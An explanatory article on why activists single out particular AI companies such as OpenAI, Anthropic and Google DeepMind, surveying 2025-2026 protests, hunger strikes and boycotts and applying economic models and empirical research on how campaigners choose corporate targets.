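# Activist targeting of AI companies: why protests single out particular employers, and whether it works

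## What does it mean to single out an AI company?

Activist targeting of AI companies means putting public pressure on named AI developers to change how they, or the industry around them, behave. On Saturday 11 July 2026, for example, hundreds of people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) includes photographs of the march. According to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* by Sloan (2026), who took part, the protesters had a single demand. They wanted the head of every major AI lab to publicly commit to pausing the development of its most advanced models if every other major lab credibly does the same.

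OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable general AI models. The marchers objected to a contest among all such companies, but they protested at the offices of these three. Other campaigners target just one company.

### Basic terms

A target is the company that a campaign names and pressures, which may not be the company doing the most harm. In March 2026, protesters gathered at OpenAI over its new contract with the US Defense Department. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* pointed out that Google also had a contract with the department.

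Social scientists use the term private politics for attempts to change a company's conduct through direct pressure, and public politics for attempts to change it through laws, regulators or courts. Campaigns against AI companies often mix the two, so where a protest takes place is a poor guide to who could meet its demands. When Stop AI (2025) announced a protest at OpenAI's office for 25 July 2025, the group demanded that governments permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as smarter-than-human AI. OpenAI has no power to grant such a ban. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who organises Stop the AI Race, planned another San Francisco march from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, and asked the mayor and the board of supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

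A concession is a change the target makes that meets at least part of the demand, and a company's responsiveness is how likely it is to concede under pressure. Microsoft made a partial concession in September 2025 when it ended an Israeli military unit's access to some cloud and AI services, after reports of a surveillance system that collected millions of Palestinian phone calls. Arab News' *Protesters persist in demanding Microsoft cut all ties to Israel* describes campaigners who kept demanding a complete break. Calling the change a concession does not show what caused it, since both the press reports and a series of staff protests came before it.

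In a race dynamic, each company keeps going because it expects its rivals to. By July 2026, leading AI developers were converging on the view that progress might soon demand a slowdown but that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) attributes this to the risk that a company slowing by itself would lose ground to less cautious rivals. If that is right, protesters could persuade the company they target without changing the industry's pace. The argument also gives executives a convenient reason to refuse protesters' demands.

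### Forms of pressure

The simplest way to single out a company is to protest outside its office. A protest takes little to organise and can reach both the staff at the door and people who later see the news. At the March rally outside OpenAI, Platformer's reporter saw people who appeared to be employees avoid eye contact as they walked in and out, while protesters chanted "Quit your job!"

Hunger strikers address the same people but make themselves harder to ignore. On 1 September 2025, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), the activist Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters and called on its management, directors and employees to stop. Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind's London office days later. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate activists have used hunger strikes to press governments,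 whereas the AI strikers addressed the labs directly. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest does not pressure a company, but that "coming every day" and "actually being annoying" does.

Blockading an entrance also disrupts the company directly, because staff cannot get in and the company has to deal with the obstruction. Before a sit-in planned for October 2024, a Stop AI organiser said in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group could make trouble for the company and draw public attention, but that stopping AI development would take many communities acting together. Some blockaders also want to make their case in court. Stop AI welcomed the trial of its members as a chance to put the threat of human extinction before an ordinary jury.

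In a consumer boycott, organisers appeal to customers and hope that lost revenue will influence executives and investors. Supporters of QuitGPT, the boycott of ChatGPT, can take part by quitting the chatbot, cancelling a paid subscription or spreading the word, according to Futurism. Large institutions are customers too. QuitGPT's organisers say one supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. They gave this account in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. The university is a secondary target, meaning a customer, supplier, investor or partner that campaigners press in order to influence the company they are targeting.

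Employees who sign a staff petition usually address their own executives, who depend on their work. The Nation (2025) reported more than 2,100 signatures on an internal petition against Microsoft's business with the Israeli military, and more than 200 pledges to refuse work on the military's requests. The pledge is much stronger because it threatens to withhold labor. Staff can also appeal to the government instead of their employer. "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, targeted no single company. Axios described it as an appeal to Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

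A shareholder resolution is a proposal that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Its sponsors try to influence the board, partly by persuading the large funds that hold most of the votes. Sponsors must own shares, and the public could not buy Anthropic's on an exchange until 19 November 2026. That day, a group called Stop Funding Billionaires appealed to investors more crudely, by protesting at the Nasdaq building in New York. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, the group argued that pension funds and workers' retirement savings would bear the losses if the shares fell.

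Residents who oppose a data centre, the warehouse of computers that AI models run on, mostly try to influence local and state officials with power over land, electricity and water. Platformer reported that about 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital over data centres in February 2026. This kind of protest singles out a place more than a company, because the pressure falls on whichever company wants to build there.

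### The main groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to halt what the group calls dangerous frontier AI. It has local chapters in several countries, and Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. PauseAI requires its protesters to pledge nonviolence and to obey all applicable laws.

That second rule led to a split. Sam Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out". The two launched Stop AI in 2024, but the group says it removed both of them in 2025. Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently and destroy existing general-purpose models, down to the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its members are willing to break the law by blocking roads and barricading entrances, but they promise never to turn violent. The group aims to draw 3.5 per cent of the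 population into peaceful protest. It takes that threshold from research on campaigns against tyrannical governments, and it is doubtful that the figure applies to a campaign for a technology ban.

Stop the AI Race organises marches for a conditional pause, in which a developer promises to stop if every other major developer does. It asks chief executives only for a public statement, which is a much smaller request than Stop AI's. The group announced its March event as peaceful and nonviolent (Stop The AI Race, 2026).

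QuitGPT's organisers say they are not against AI. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Donald Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and they want the company to refuse to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Cancelling a subscription is legal, which helps explain how the campaign recruited far beyond the usual protesters.

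No Azure for Apartheid is a group of current and former Microsoft employees, named after the company's cloud computing service, Azure. Its online petition, *Microsoft*, first demands that the company end all Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government, and also asks it to disclose its ties to Israel. This complaint is about one customer more than AI itself, and Microsoft could resolve it without waiting for any rival to act. The group's members are willing to trespass and to lose their jobs. Progressive International's *How Microsoft workers helped halt a major contract with the Israeli military* (2025) describes with approval their sit-in in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

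The Midas Project, which calls itself a watchdog nonprofit, campaigns through documents rather than demonstrations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee when The Verge profiled the group in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. With the Tech Oversight Project (2025), another watchdog, it released The OpenAI Files, a report opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure away from nonprofit control. An open letter asking the company to be transparent about that plan drew more than 10,000 signatures. The Midas Project's published work involves no lawbreaking.

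### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Figures for the size of these campaigns sometimes differ between sources. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people at the starting point of the march on 21 March 2026, while the organisers' event page lists 189 attendees, which probably reflects sign-ups. Independent counts of the November crowd at Anthropic agree, with *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (KQED, 2026) and *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) both putting it above 100.

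Not every event in the record is aimed at an AI developer or at a company's own decisions. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes about two dozen people outside a technology conference. In KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026), protesters stood at OpenAI's headquarters but called on Congress to act.

| Date | Company | Campaign and demand | Size | Source |
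|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | The OpenAI Files: no restructuring that weakens its legal duties to the public | Report by two nonprofits | Tech Oversight Project |
| August 2025 | Microsoft | No Azure for Apartheid: end contracts with the Israeli military and government | Dozens on campus | Buncombe |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Hunger strike: stop the race to general intelligence | One person, 30 days | Morgan |
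| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Hunger strike: conditional pause | Trazzi, one week | Transformer |
| From February 2026 | OpenAI | QuitGPT: end political donations, refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons | 700,000 claimed in February, 4.5 million later | Futurism; *Raving Against the Machine* |
| Late February 2026 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta | March against AI in general | Up to 500, by the organisers' count | Platformer |
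| Early March 2026 | OpenAI | QuitGPT rally: no surveillance or autonomous weapons | About three dozen | Platformer |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Stop the AI Race: conditional pause | Dozens to 189 | Campbell; Stop The AI Race |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race: conditional pause | Low hundreds | Hunter; Sloan |
| 17 September 2026 | None (Dreamforce conference) | Stop the AI Race rally | About two dozen | Torrez |
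| October 2026 | OpenAI | Freeze AI Now: a freeze on rapid development, regulation by Congress | Part of a nationwide protest | KQED |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | Ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and training their successors) | Over 100 | KQED; Pho |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, at the Nasdaq | Stop Funding Billionaires: opposition to the share listing | At least four people blocking the door | Wilkins |

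The table's Microsoft row comes from *Microsoft workers occupy HQ in protest against company’s ties to Israeli military* (Buncombe, 2025), which described current and former staff occupying a space they named the "Free Zone". Unlike the other figures, QuitGPT's totals count people who joined through social media or a petition. Psst.org did not verify these totals, and the campaign's rally at OpenAI drew about three dozen people. Excluding that boycott, the largest crowd in the table is about 500 people.

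### Four meanings of "effective"

People who argue about whether these campaigns work often have different results in mind. The narrowest result is a concession by the company. An observer can check this against the original demand, but has to decide how large a concession counts as success. For example, No Azure for Apartheid asked Microsoft to end every contract with the Israeli military and government, and the company withdrew some services from one unit.

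Campaigners may also hope that targeting one company will cause its rivals to change, an effect called spillover. QuitGPT's organisers say that if they can hurt ChatGPT, they can hold every other major company to account for similar practices. But a rival may instead take over the business that a company loses. After Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026, OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the military's lead AI vendor.

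Protests can shift public attention or the law even when no company changes its behavior. Transformer cites a British precedent, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that its direct action had failed. But researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with drawing much more attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups gained support and policy changed. Such effects have to be measured through polls, news coverage and bills, and they are harder to trace to any one protest than a cancelled contract is.

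The last result is growth of the movement, in members, organisers and money. Elmore has said that PauseAI US's protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Platformer's reporter thought the QuitGPT rally was perhaps the first draft of a movement. Growth matters to campaigners mainly as a means to the other three results. Repeated head counts by outsiders are better evidence of it than petition totals.

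The hunger strikes of September 2025 had different results on each count. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded, according to Morgan. The following January, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been the main request of the strike outside his company. But his remark did not commit DeepMind to anything, and the timing alone does not show that the strike prompted it. No rival lab adopted a pause. The strikers got modest attention, with coverage in Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, but this is far short of legislation. By March, Trazzi was leading a march to three companies with the same demand.

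## What makes one company a better target than another?

Campaigners who object to a whole industry rarely have the money or people to take on every company in it, so they have to choose which to target. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, built a mathematical model of that choice. Their examples are timber companies, banks and carmakers, but the model applies to any company that campaigners might pressure directly.

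### A campaign as an offer

In the model, campaigners make the company a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They make a demand, promise a reward if the company meets it, and threaten harm if it refuses. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval, or a credible promise to leave the company alone in future. The harm might be a boycott, bad publicity, a disrupted office, personal criticism of executives, or students obstructing the company's recruiters.

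A company that cares only about its profits will concede if

profit after the change + reward ≥ present profit − harm

Suppose a company earns 100 now and would earn 94 after making the change campaigners want, and that their praise is worth 2 to it. Conceding would leave it with 96, so it will concede if the campaigners can cost it at least 4. Otherwise it will refuse and wait for the campaign to end.

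Campaigners have no reason to ask for less than the company would accept, so they raise the demand until the company would lose as much profit by conceding as it would from the harm the campaign could do. Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion because the target would have been better off if the campaigners had never approached it, whereas two firms that sign a contract both expect to gain. The comparison is about the form of the offer, not the merits of the cause.

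Some companies refuse on principle to give in to pressure, even when they would lose less by conceding. Campaigners cannot be sure in advance whether a company is like this, so the model includes a probability, p, that the company is responsive, meaning that it will concede if a campaign makes conceding worth its while. If p is 0.2, campaigners think there is a one in five chance that the company is responsive.

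Events can change p quickly. Baron and Diermeier quote a Wall Street Journal writer on why large American banks gave in to the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group that objected to the projects they financed. The writer thought three years of scandal had left the banks without the courage or credibility to resist. The group had begun its campaign two years before the scandals became public, so it cannot have chosen the banks for that reason.

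Four other numbers describe the costs and the stakes:

- β (beta) is how costly it is for campaigners to harm the company. It is low for a famous consumer brand and high for a maker of industrial equipment that the public never buys.
- α (alpha) is how costly it is to reward the company. It is usually high, because a seal of approval may need constant checking.
- η (eta) is how much profit the company loses for each unit of change.
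- γ (gamma) is how much the campaigners value each unit of change.

In Baron and Diermeier's example, the campaigners' costs rise with the square of the reward or harm they deliver, so doing twice as much harm costs four times as much. They pay for the reward only if the company concedes, and for the harm only if it refuses.

### A worked example

Setting all four numbers to 1 makes it possible to see what p does by itself. The campaigners' expected gain, compared with doing nothing, is

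p × (change − reward²) − (1 − p) × harm²

Each unit of change now costs the company one unit of profit, so the largest change it will accept equals the reward plus the harm. Raising the reward by one unit therefore gets the campaigners one more unit of change. They should keep raising it until the cost of a further increase equals its benefit, which happens at a reward of 1/2. They receive the benefit and bear the cost only if the company concedes, so p does not affect the reward they should choose.

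An extra unit of harm also allows them to demand an extra unit of change, but here the benefit and the cost come in different events. They get the change with probability p and have to carry out the threat with probability 1 − p. The best threat is the one at which p equals 2(1 − p) times the harm. This gives:

- reward = 1/2
- harm = p / (2(1 − p))
- demanded change = 1 / (2(1 − p))
- gain = p / (4(1 − p))

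| Chance that the company is responsive (p) | Demanded change | Threatened harm | Reward | Campaigners' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A company with a 50% chance of being responsive is four times as attractive a target as one with a 20% chance, although it is only two and a half times as likely to be responsive. It is more attractive than the odds of success alone would suggest because campaigners can also demand more from it. When they expect a company to give in, they can make heavier threats with little risk of having to carry them out, and heavier threats support bigger demands. The companies most open to persuasion therefore face the harshest campaigns, which gives companies a motive to look tougher than they are.

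The gain grows without limit as p approaches 1, which is unrealistic. Baron and Diermeier note that the campaigners' budget would cap the threat long before that. The figures are useful for comparing targets but are not measurements.

The other parameters can outweigh p. In the general formula, the gain rises with the square of γ, the value campaigners place on the change, and falls with the square of η, the company's cost of making it. A company with a p of 0.2 is as good a target as one with a p of 0.5 if the change would cost it half as much, or if campaigners value change there twice as much. That gives campaigners a reason to target an industry leader that will probably refuse. The cost of doing harm, β, matters less. A lower β alone would make up for the same difference in p only if campaigners could harm the first company at a sixteenth of the cost.

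The same arithmetic helps explain why people who fear human extinction target companies that are unlikely to agree to a pause. If γ is enormous, a campaign is worthwhile even when p is small. But a high value placed on a pause raises the gain from targeting any leading laboratory, so it does little to help campaigners choose between them.

In the worked example, campaigners gain the same amount from targeting the best company in an industry as from targeting the worst, because they value each unit of improvement equally wherever the company starts. Under other assumptions, a company's current behavior can matter, but whether better or worse behavior makes it a better target depends on the assumptions. The model therefore does not generally support the common idea that campaigners should target the worst offender.

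### What the model leaves out

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the company can only accept the whole demand or reject it. This rule keeps the mathematics simple, but real companies often do something in between, as Microsoft did when it made a partial concession over its Israeli contracts. A single p is also a crude description of a company, because executives might readily agree to publish a safety policy but refuse under any pressure to stop training new models.

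In the model, harming a company is also purely a burden on the campaigners, which they would rather avoid. Baron and Diermeier acknowledge that carrying out a threat can attract reporters and donations, and that some activists regard an arrest as a badge of courage. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* describes boycotts as a means of expression that can damage a company's reputation whether or not they reduce its sales. Stop AI clearly gains something from being refused, since it welcomed its members' trial as a chance to address a jury. A low p is only a mild drawback for such a group, and a famous address may matter more.

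The basic model has only one campaigning group, but in practice several groups may press the same company and affect one another's chances. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a later paper on private politics, distinguishes confrontational activists from cooperative ones who work with companies. The stronger the threat from confrontational groups, the more cooperative groups can get from companies. A moderate group might therefore do best at a company that a radical group is already harassing, even if it would never have picked that company on its own.

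Finally, the model contains no rival companies, and Baron and Diermeier acknowledge that it cannot settle whether campaigners should take on an industry's companies one at a time or all together. The first company to concede takes on costs that its competitors have avoided, and those competitors may exploit its weakness. This raises its cost of conceding (η) and makes it a poorer target. Baron and Diermeier also describe an opposing effect, in which a victory brings in donations that pay for a harder campaign against the next company, so the first to concede may fare better than those that follow.

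### Why name only one company?

Baron and Diermeier argue that activists name a single company, even when their complaint concerns the whole industry, partly because this makes it easier for the public to take part. A driver can boycott one oil company by using a different petrol station, but boycotting all petrol means giving up the car. Similarly, QuitGPT's supporters can switch from ChatGPT to another chatbot.

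Ease of participation explains why a boycott would single out one AI company, but it is a much weaker explanation for demonstrations. Marching takes roughly the same effort whichever company the marchers walk to, and in July 2026 Stop the AI Race visited three in one day.

Their other reason is a domino effect, in which competitors change their practices to avoid becoming the next target. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the sale of wood from old-growth forests, and began with Home Depot because it was the largest and fastest-growing home improvement chain and had a strong brand. After Home Depot agreed to phase out the wood, the group turned to Lowe's, a competitor. It prepared advertisements aimed at women, who made most decisions about home remodelling and whom it thought more sympathetic to its cause. Lowe's agreed before any of them ran.

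A company that has conceded also has a reason to press its competitors to do the same. Its profits are now lower than those of competitors that have not changed, so it wants them to bear the same costs. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network, the bank's chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call the group's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes. The group accepted, and Bank of America conceded immediately and JP Morgan Chase after a year. Citigroup had held out for three years.

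These stories all come from one unusually successful organisation, and Baron and Diermeier use them to illustrate their theory rather than to test it. They also show how much campaigners must do to create a domino effect, because rivals have to believe they could be next. The Rainforest Action Network expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It had an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million and planned no more than three campaigns at a time. It once campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although its prospects had looked poor from early on. An AI company that watches a rival go through a week of hunger strikes or an afternoon of speeches has much less reason to act in advance.

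### Ford or General Motors?

When the Rainforest Action Network decided to press an American carmaker over climate change, it chose Ford, even though General Motors had shown more opposition to measures against global warming. Baron and Diermeier report four reasons for the choice.

Ford sold its cars mainly under one name, while General Motors spread its sales over Chevrolet, Buick, Cadillac and half a dozen other brands. Damage to the name "Ford" would hurt the whole company, so β was lower. Ford's chairman and chief executive, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes, and campaigners thought he might welcome a reason to do more, which suggested a higher p. The Sierra Club and other groups were already campaigning against Ford, so each new protest added to existing pressure. Ford also had the lowest average fuel economy of the American carmakers.

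Bill Ford's sympathies had also led the company to pledge that it would improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 per cent by 2005. When the company then announced that it would miss the goal because customers wanted large vehicles, campaigners could hold it to its own standard.

Ford had the greener chief executive but the less fuel-efficient cars, so a campaigner looking for a responsive company and one looking for the worst offender could both have picked it. The case is therefore not simply one of activists passing over the bad company and punishing the good one. The choice of Citigroup is also hard to attribute to a single motive. The Rainforest Action Network chose it as the industry's leader and worst offender, and also because it had large credit card and consumer banking businesses that a campaign could damage.

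Other activists have chosen their targets differently. Environmental groups boycotted ExxonMobil because they considered its record worse than its competitors'. Fair-trade coffee campaigners targeted Starbucks, which had promoted an image of social responsibility. Nike was the best-known company in its industry and the most combative. Baron and Diermeier suggest that a combative company can be a useful target because it may overreact and attract press coverage.

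### When the possible targets compete with each other

Jose Miguel Abito, David Besanko and Diermeier later added competition to the theory, starting from a model that centres on a company's reputation. In that model, published in *Private Politics and Public Interest* (2014), a good reputation raises profits, but each further improvement adds less than the one before. A company with a damaged reputation therefore gains more from improving it than an admired company does, so campaigners who damage a company's reputation can expect it to behave better afterwards. A company that faces the threat of a campaign will also do more good works in advance, as a kind of insurance. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier call such voluntary limits on a company's own conduct "private regulation".

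*Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) extended this model to two possible targets. If the two are in different industries, campaigners tend to choose the one that has the weaker reputation or cares more about its reputation. This helps explain secondary targeting, since a well-known shop may care far more about its reputation than the obscure supplier that does the damage.

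If two companies compete in the same industry, the choice depends on how closely their products compete. When the products differ enough that one company's actions have little effect on the other, campaigners tend to choose the company already more inclined to regulate itself, which may be the market leader or the company that takes a longer view. When the products are nearly identical, as with a commodity such as steel, campaigners tend to choose the company less inclined to regulate itself.

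A plausible explanation is that a commodity producer's customers will switch suppliers over a small difference in price. If campaigners raise the better company's costs, its sales go to the worse one and the industry as a whole may not improve. Customers who prefer a company's product for its own sake are slower to leave, so the better company can absorb the cost and keep its business.

AI models are interchangeable for some customers but not for others. Someone who wants help with an email may find the leading chatbots much alike. A customer that wants what a cautious company refuses to sell simply takes its business elsewhere, and the Pentagon quickly turned to OpenAI after its dispute with Anthropic. But some users choose a company partly for its conduct, and QuitGPT's organisers rely on them. An institution that has built its software around one company's models may also find it troublesome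 to switch.

The demand therefore matters as much as the product. If campaigners ask a company to publish its safety tests or stop making political donations, its competitors gain little, and the case for choosing the more willing company is fairly good. But if they ask it to withhold a service or slow down development, rivals can take what it gives up. AI then looks much more like a commodity industry, and by this reasoning campaigners should pressure the company least inclined to restrain itself. A conditional pause would avoid this problem in principle.

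In *Radical Activism and Self-regulation*, Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2022) consider how activists who use nonviolent civil disobedience could get the highest environmental standards from a whole group of companies. They recommend disrupting the companies that pollute most and are least vulnerable to disruption, and guaranteeing the others that they will be left alone in exchange for a concession. Campaigners in Baron and Diermeier's model look for a company that will yield, because they want the most from one encounter. When the goal is to get the most from the whole industry, the threat of disruption is valuable mainly because other companies will make concessions to avoid it.

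Such a plan works only if companies believe the guarantee. That would be hard to achieve in AI, because Stop AI could still target a company that had satisfied PauseAI. Baron and Diermeier noticed the same problem at Starbucks, where concessions to moderate groups led more radical groups to target the company.

### Which companies do activists actually choose?

In 2005, Baron and Diermeier wrote that no rigorous study had explained why activists choose some companies over others. They also warned that if campaigners select companies that are likely to give in, the success rate among those companies will exaggerate what a campaign could achieve against an ordinary company. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) was one of the first attempts to address both problems. Lenox and Eesley derived predictions from a simple model about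 which companies activists select and how those companies respond, then tested them on environmental campaigns against American companies between 1988 and 2003.

*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) used data on corporate boycotts and found that companies with better reputations were more likely to be boycotted, as were companies that made more claims about their social responsibility. King and McDonnell suggest that a virtuous image raises expectations, which makes bad behavior more noticeable, and that activists want the attention that comes with targeting a respected company.

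The study measured social responsibility by counting a company's announcements about it in the six months before a boycott. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an earlier version for the online journal Jotwell, pointed out that announcements may be a poor guide to what a company really does, and that activists may see through them. If so, the result would show that activists target companies that boast, which is much less troubling than targeting companies that behave well.

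Another set of boycott figures need not contradict the finding, because a small group of companies can be rare among targets and still run a high risk. The Kellogg School of Management describes research by Brayden King, who also co-wrote the study, on 133 boycotts against 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies near the top of Fortune magazine's "Most Admired" list were unusual targets, and boycotts against them drew more press coverage for that reason. Suppose that 5 companies out of 100 are greatly admired, and that activists boycott 2 of those 5 and 10 of the other 95. Only one target in six is an admired company, but admired companies face a 40 per cent risk of boycott, against about 11 per cent for the rest.

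King's figures cover only boycotts reported by five national newspapers. If editors prefer stories about famous companies, boycotts of obscure ones will be missing from the count, and fame will appear to attract more activism than it does.

Two sociologists, Tim Bartley and Curtis Child, got around this problem in a study of the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s. As Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) recounts, they used reports in trade journals to track 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000. In 1994, newspapers covered only about a quarter of the companies that Bartley and Child identified as targets, and in 1996 about half.

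Activists targeted 26.5 per cent of the 151 companies, most of them in more than one year. Larger companies were more likely to be targeted. Being a major advertiser or brand-builder more than doubled a company's odds of being targeted in a given year, and a good reputation in the business world multiplied them by nearly 2.5. Both results held after the researchers controlled for size. Having many foreign factories made no general difference, even though the protesters were supposedly angry about globalization.

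Social responsibility had a weaker effect in this study than in King and McDonnell's study of boycotts. Neither a charitable foundation nor a place on an index of responsible companies clearly raised the risk by itself, but these links did seem to matter in combination with other traits. Large companies with strong brands, good reputations, a foundation and a place on the index almost always became major targets. King and McDonnell measured responsibility by recent announcements, while this study used longer-standing connections, so both findings may be right.

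Tultex, which made sportswear, used a cramped factory in the Mexican city of Aguascalientes. A nearby factory with similar wages, hours and recruitment of young women made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Activists scrutinised Liz Claiborne over its Central American suppliers but left Tultex alone. Tultex had put little effort into giving its brands a meaning, and the business world did not think highly of it. Bartley calls companies like Liz Claiborne "shameable". He told Ohio State that nearly all the large clothing companies could credibly be accused of benefiting from sweatshops, but that activists named and shamed only a small subset.

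Companies' conduct may still explain part of the pattern. Those most likely to be targeted designed and marketed clothes but owned no factories, and Bartley suspected, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that they squeezed their suppliers more ruthlessly than others did. The study did not measure how each company treated its workers. So the evidence shows that brand and reputation attracted campaigners, but not that campaigners ignored which companies behaved worst.

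It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Size and fame can help explain why protesters target OpenAI rather than a small, little-known company, but they explain less about the choice among a handful of developers that are all large and famous. Bartley and Child also suspected that targets would vary by cause. They expected direct contact with consumers to matter most when people worry about their own health or safety, as with genetically modified food, and a company's broader image to matter more when people act on behalf of distant strangers. Fear of advanced AI fits neither case well. Protesters believe that they are in danger themselves, but the danger they describe does not come from using the product, so switching to another would not protect them.

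None of these findings directly tests p, the willingness to give in. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) came closer by looking at how companies had treated activists in the past. Scholars had disagreed about whether activists prefer companies that have proved receptive, because they concede without much effort, or the most resistant companies, because they provoke the outrage that brings people out to protest. The paper proposed that both views were right, so that companies at either extreme attract the most activism and neutral ones the least, and tested this on 300 large companies over fifteen years.

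Baron and Diermeier's model predicts the receptive end of that pattern. The resistant end is harder to explain, because in the worked example a lower p always means a poorer target. Outrage could offset this by lowering the cost of doing harm, but the cost would have to fall a long way. It seems more likely that groups which seek out stubborn companies want something other than a quick concession, such as publicity or new members. Two campaigns against the same industry could then sensibly choose opposite kinds of target.

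Being targeted can also change how willing a company is to concede. *A dynamic process model of private politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) found that companies that activists frequently challenged were more likely to set up internal arrangements for managing social issues, and that those arrangements made them more accountable and more receptive to later challenges. This may help explain Bartley and Child's finding that companies that had been targeted once were more likely to be targeted again. A simpler possibility is that whatever drew activists the first time was still there.

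Campaigners who cannot observe p may look to the chief executive for clues, as the Rainforest Action Network did with Bill Ford. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) studied whether people do this in *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure*. They looked at when lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender employees formed groups at major companies between 1985 and 2004, a period when joining one was risky, and used political donations to measure each chief executive's politics. Employees were more likely to organise under liberal chief executives, and the link was stronger where the chief executive had more power, where the workplace was more conservative, and while the movement was young.

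The employees in the study were deciding whether to speak up at their own company, whereas outside campaigners choose among several. A sympathetic chief executive makes success more likely for both groups, but also lowers an employee's risk of being punished for trying. Outside campaigners have no job there to lose, so the chief executive's politics should matter less to them than to the employees.

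## Why have campaigners chosen OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic?

Campaigners have explained their choice of AI companies on event pages, in interviews and in online arguments with one another. Most gave several reasons, and their criteria varied. The organisers of the ChatGPT boycott wanted a company they could hurt, while a supporter of the hunger strike at Anthropic thought the company might listen.

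### OpenAI

The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT began with two political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers say in *Raving Against the Machine* that they thought this should have been a huge story, because OpenAI started as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity. They say that when they told their friends, the friends said they would just switch to another chatbot.

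In February 2026, QuitGPT explained on its website why it singled out ChatGPT if all the AI companies are bad. The organisers wrote that the Brockmans and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given Trump 26 times as much as any other major AI company. They also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model, that OpenAI was spending money to stop states from regulating AI, and that ChatGPT harmed some users' mental health.

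The organisers overstate some of this. They call OpenAI's executives Trump's biggest donors, but by their own account this is true only of the fund's latest filing, and Crypto.com gave more over the whole of 2025. The Brockmans gave the $25 million personally, so the campaign asks executives as well as the company to change.

Blame also cannot fully explain the choice. QuitGPT's organisers agreed on the same page that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was "way worse" than OpenAI, but said hardly anyone used its chatbot, Grok, so there was little to boycott.

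ChatGPT was a better target because it had customers to lose. The organisers described it as the biggest chatbot in the world but thought its lead was fragile. They said it was losing market share, that OpenAI was losing three times as much money as it earned, and that many of its young and progressive users did not know about the alternatives. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the organisers believed that OpenAI would be easy to harm (a low β).

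QuitGPT's organisers also wanted to warn other companies. They wrote that if they could "make an example of ChatGPT", other chief executives would think twice before getting close to Trump. The Rainforest Action Network relied on the same domino effect with Home Depot and Lowe's. But QuitGPT's list of alternatives included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so in the short run the boycott would benefit some of the companies it was meant to warn.

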